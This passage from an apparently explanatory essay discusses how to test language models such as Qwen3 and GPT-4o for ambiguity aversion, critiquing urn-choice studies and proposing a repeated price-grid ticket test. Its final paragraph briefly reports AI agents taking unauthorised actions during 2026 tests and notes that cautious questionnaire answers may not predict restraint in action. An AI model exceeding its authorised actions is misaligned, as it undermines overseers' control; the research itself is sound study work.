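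Tak and colleagues also provide evidence that risk aversion is not the cause. When the odds were known and Qwen3 was allowed to reason before answering, it chose between gambles and certain payments almost entirely by expected value. It also accepted a fair coin toss roughly when the possible gain exceeded the possible loss. Winning $8 or losing $7 on a coin toss is the same as paying $7 for a ticket that pays $15 on heads, so the model would buy such a ticket for only slightly less than its average payoff, which an investor with first-order risk aversion would not do.

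The preference for known odds was not very stable. The smallest Qwen3 model chose the known urn less often when the researchers shifted its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, but slightly more often when they told it to act sad.

The models may also be repeating a famous result. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the text described it as a bias. The study did not test ambiguity, but Ellsberg's urns are so well known that models could copy the reported human choices there too. In another experiment, the models copied a human preference for one of two equally valuable currencies, but did so less when they had to give up more.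 A test of ambiguity aversion should therefore penalize the textbook answer.

### Why choosing an urn does not reveal an interval

In the urn questions, both bets are free and neither can lose money. The model has to choose one of them, so its answers cannot show whether it would refuse to trade. A smooth ambiguity investor would also choose the known urn every time, but she does not have a no-trade interval.

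The share of answers favouring the known urn also does not measure how strong the preference is. A maxmin agent that put the chance of red between 0.49 and 0.51 would choose the known urn in all 100 trials, as would one with a range from 0.1 to 0.9. For a ticket that pays $1 on red, the first agent's no-trade interval would be 2 cents wide and the second's 80 cents. Even an expected utility maximiser that was indifferent between the urns might always break the tie in favour of the known one, since Bini and colleagues' prompt requires it to pick one.

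Asking for prices as well as choices gives more information. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026), for example, recorded how much people would stake as well as which urn they chose. But prices can mislead too. Tak and colleagues asked models for the most they would pay for ordinary items such as mugs and notebooks, and the least they would accept to sell them. The smallest Qwen3 model would pay $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17, so a dealer could profit by selling it items and buying them back. Tak and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be helpful might name a price that seems fair to the buyer, so its selling price may be a poor measure of how much it values the item.

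Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how reliably GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the option with the highest expected utility. Some of his tests use Ellsberg-style urns, but he does not test for ambiguity aversion. He notes that the kinks in maxmin make it hard to fit to such data. Smoothing them requires an extra parameter, whose effect is hard to separate from randomness in the model's choices.

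### A test with a grid of prices

A direct test would offer a model a ticket that pays $1 if red is drawn from the unknown urn, at prices from 5 to 95 cents in 5-cent steps. At each price the model could buy one ticket, sell one short, or do nothing, with the options listed in random order. The experimenter would repeat each offer many times, because a model that answered at random would sometimes refuse to trade.

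The experimenter should make each offer in a separate conversation, with a single known price and a real payment. If the experimenter showed the model all the prices at once and then picked one at random, the model could hedge by planning to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, as in Greinecker and Kuzmics's example.

The experimenter would then give the model a ticket before making the offers. The table shows what three risk-neutral agents would do if offered red tickets at 45 and 55 cents. The first two put the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6.

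| Agent | Owns no ticket | Owns a red ticket | Owns a black ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | does nothing at either price | sells at both prices | buys at both prices |
| Bewley | does nothing at either price | does nothing at either price | does nothing at either price |
| Expected utility, chance of red = 0.5 | buys at 45, sells at 55 | buys at 45, sells at 55 | buys at 45, sells at 55 |

The same offers for the known urn would serve as a control, like the spinner in Mukerji and Tallon's test. To indicate ambiguity, the interval for the unknown urn would have to extend further at both ends than the one for the known urn. Dembo and colleagues describe a similar control for the portfolio experiment with human subjects, in which the experimenters announced that all three states were equally likely.

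Repeating the offers with 10-cent and 1-cent tickets, at proportionally lower prices, would help distinguish maxmin from the smooth model, which predicts trade once the stakes are small enough.

If a model did nothing in all three columns, it might have Bewley preferences, or it might have ignored the ticket it already owned. The experimenter could check by stating the total result of each choice. For example, a model that owns a black ticket and buys a red one for 45 cents will end up with 55 cents for certain. If the model buys once it is told this, it had probably overlooked its own ticket, whereas a Bewley agent would still keep its original position.

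The test would be more informative as part of a task in which the model acts as an agent. Winning tickets could earn computing credits that the model needs to finish its work, and the ambiguous event could be a server failure, which is less likely than an urn to trigger recall of Ellsberg's work. AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026, so cautious answers to a questionnaire don't prove that a model will show restraint when it acts.
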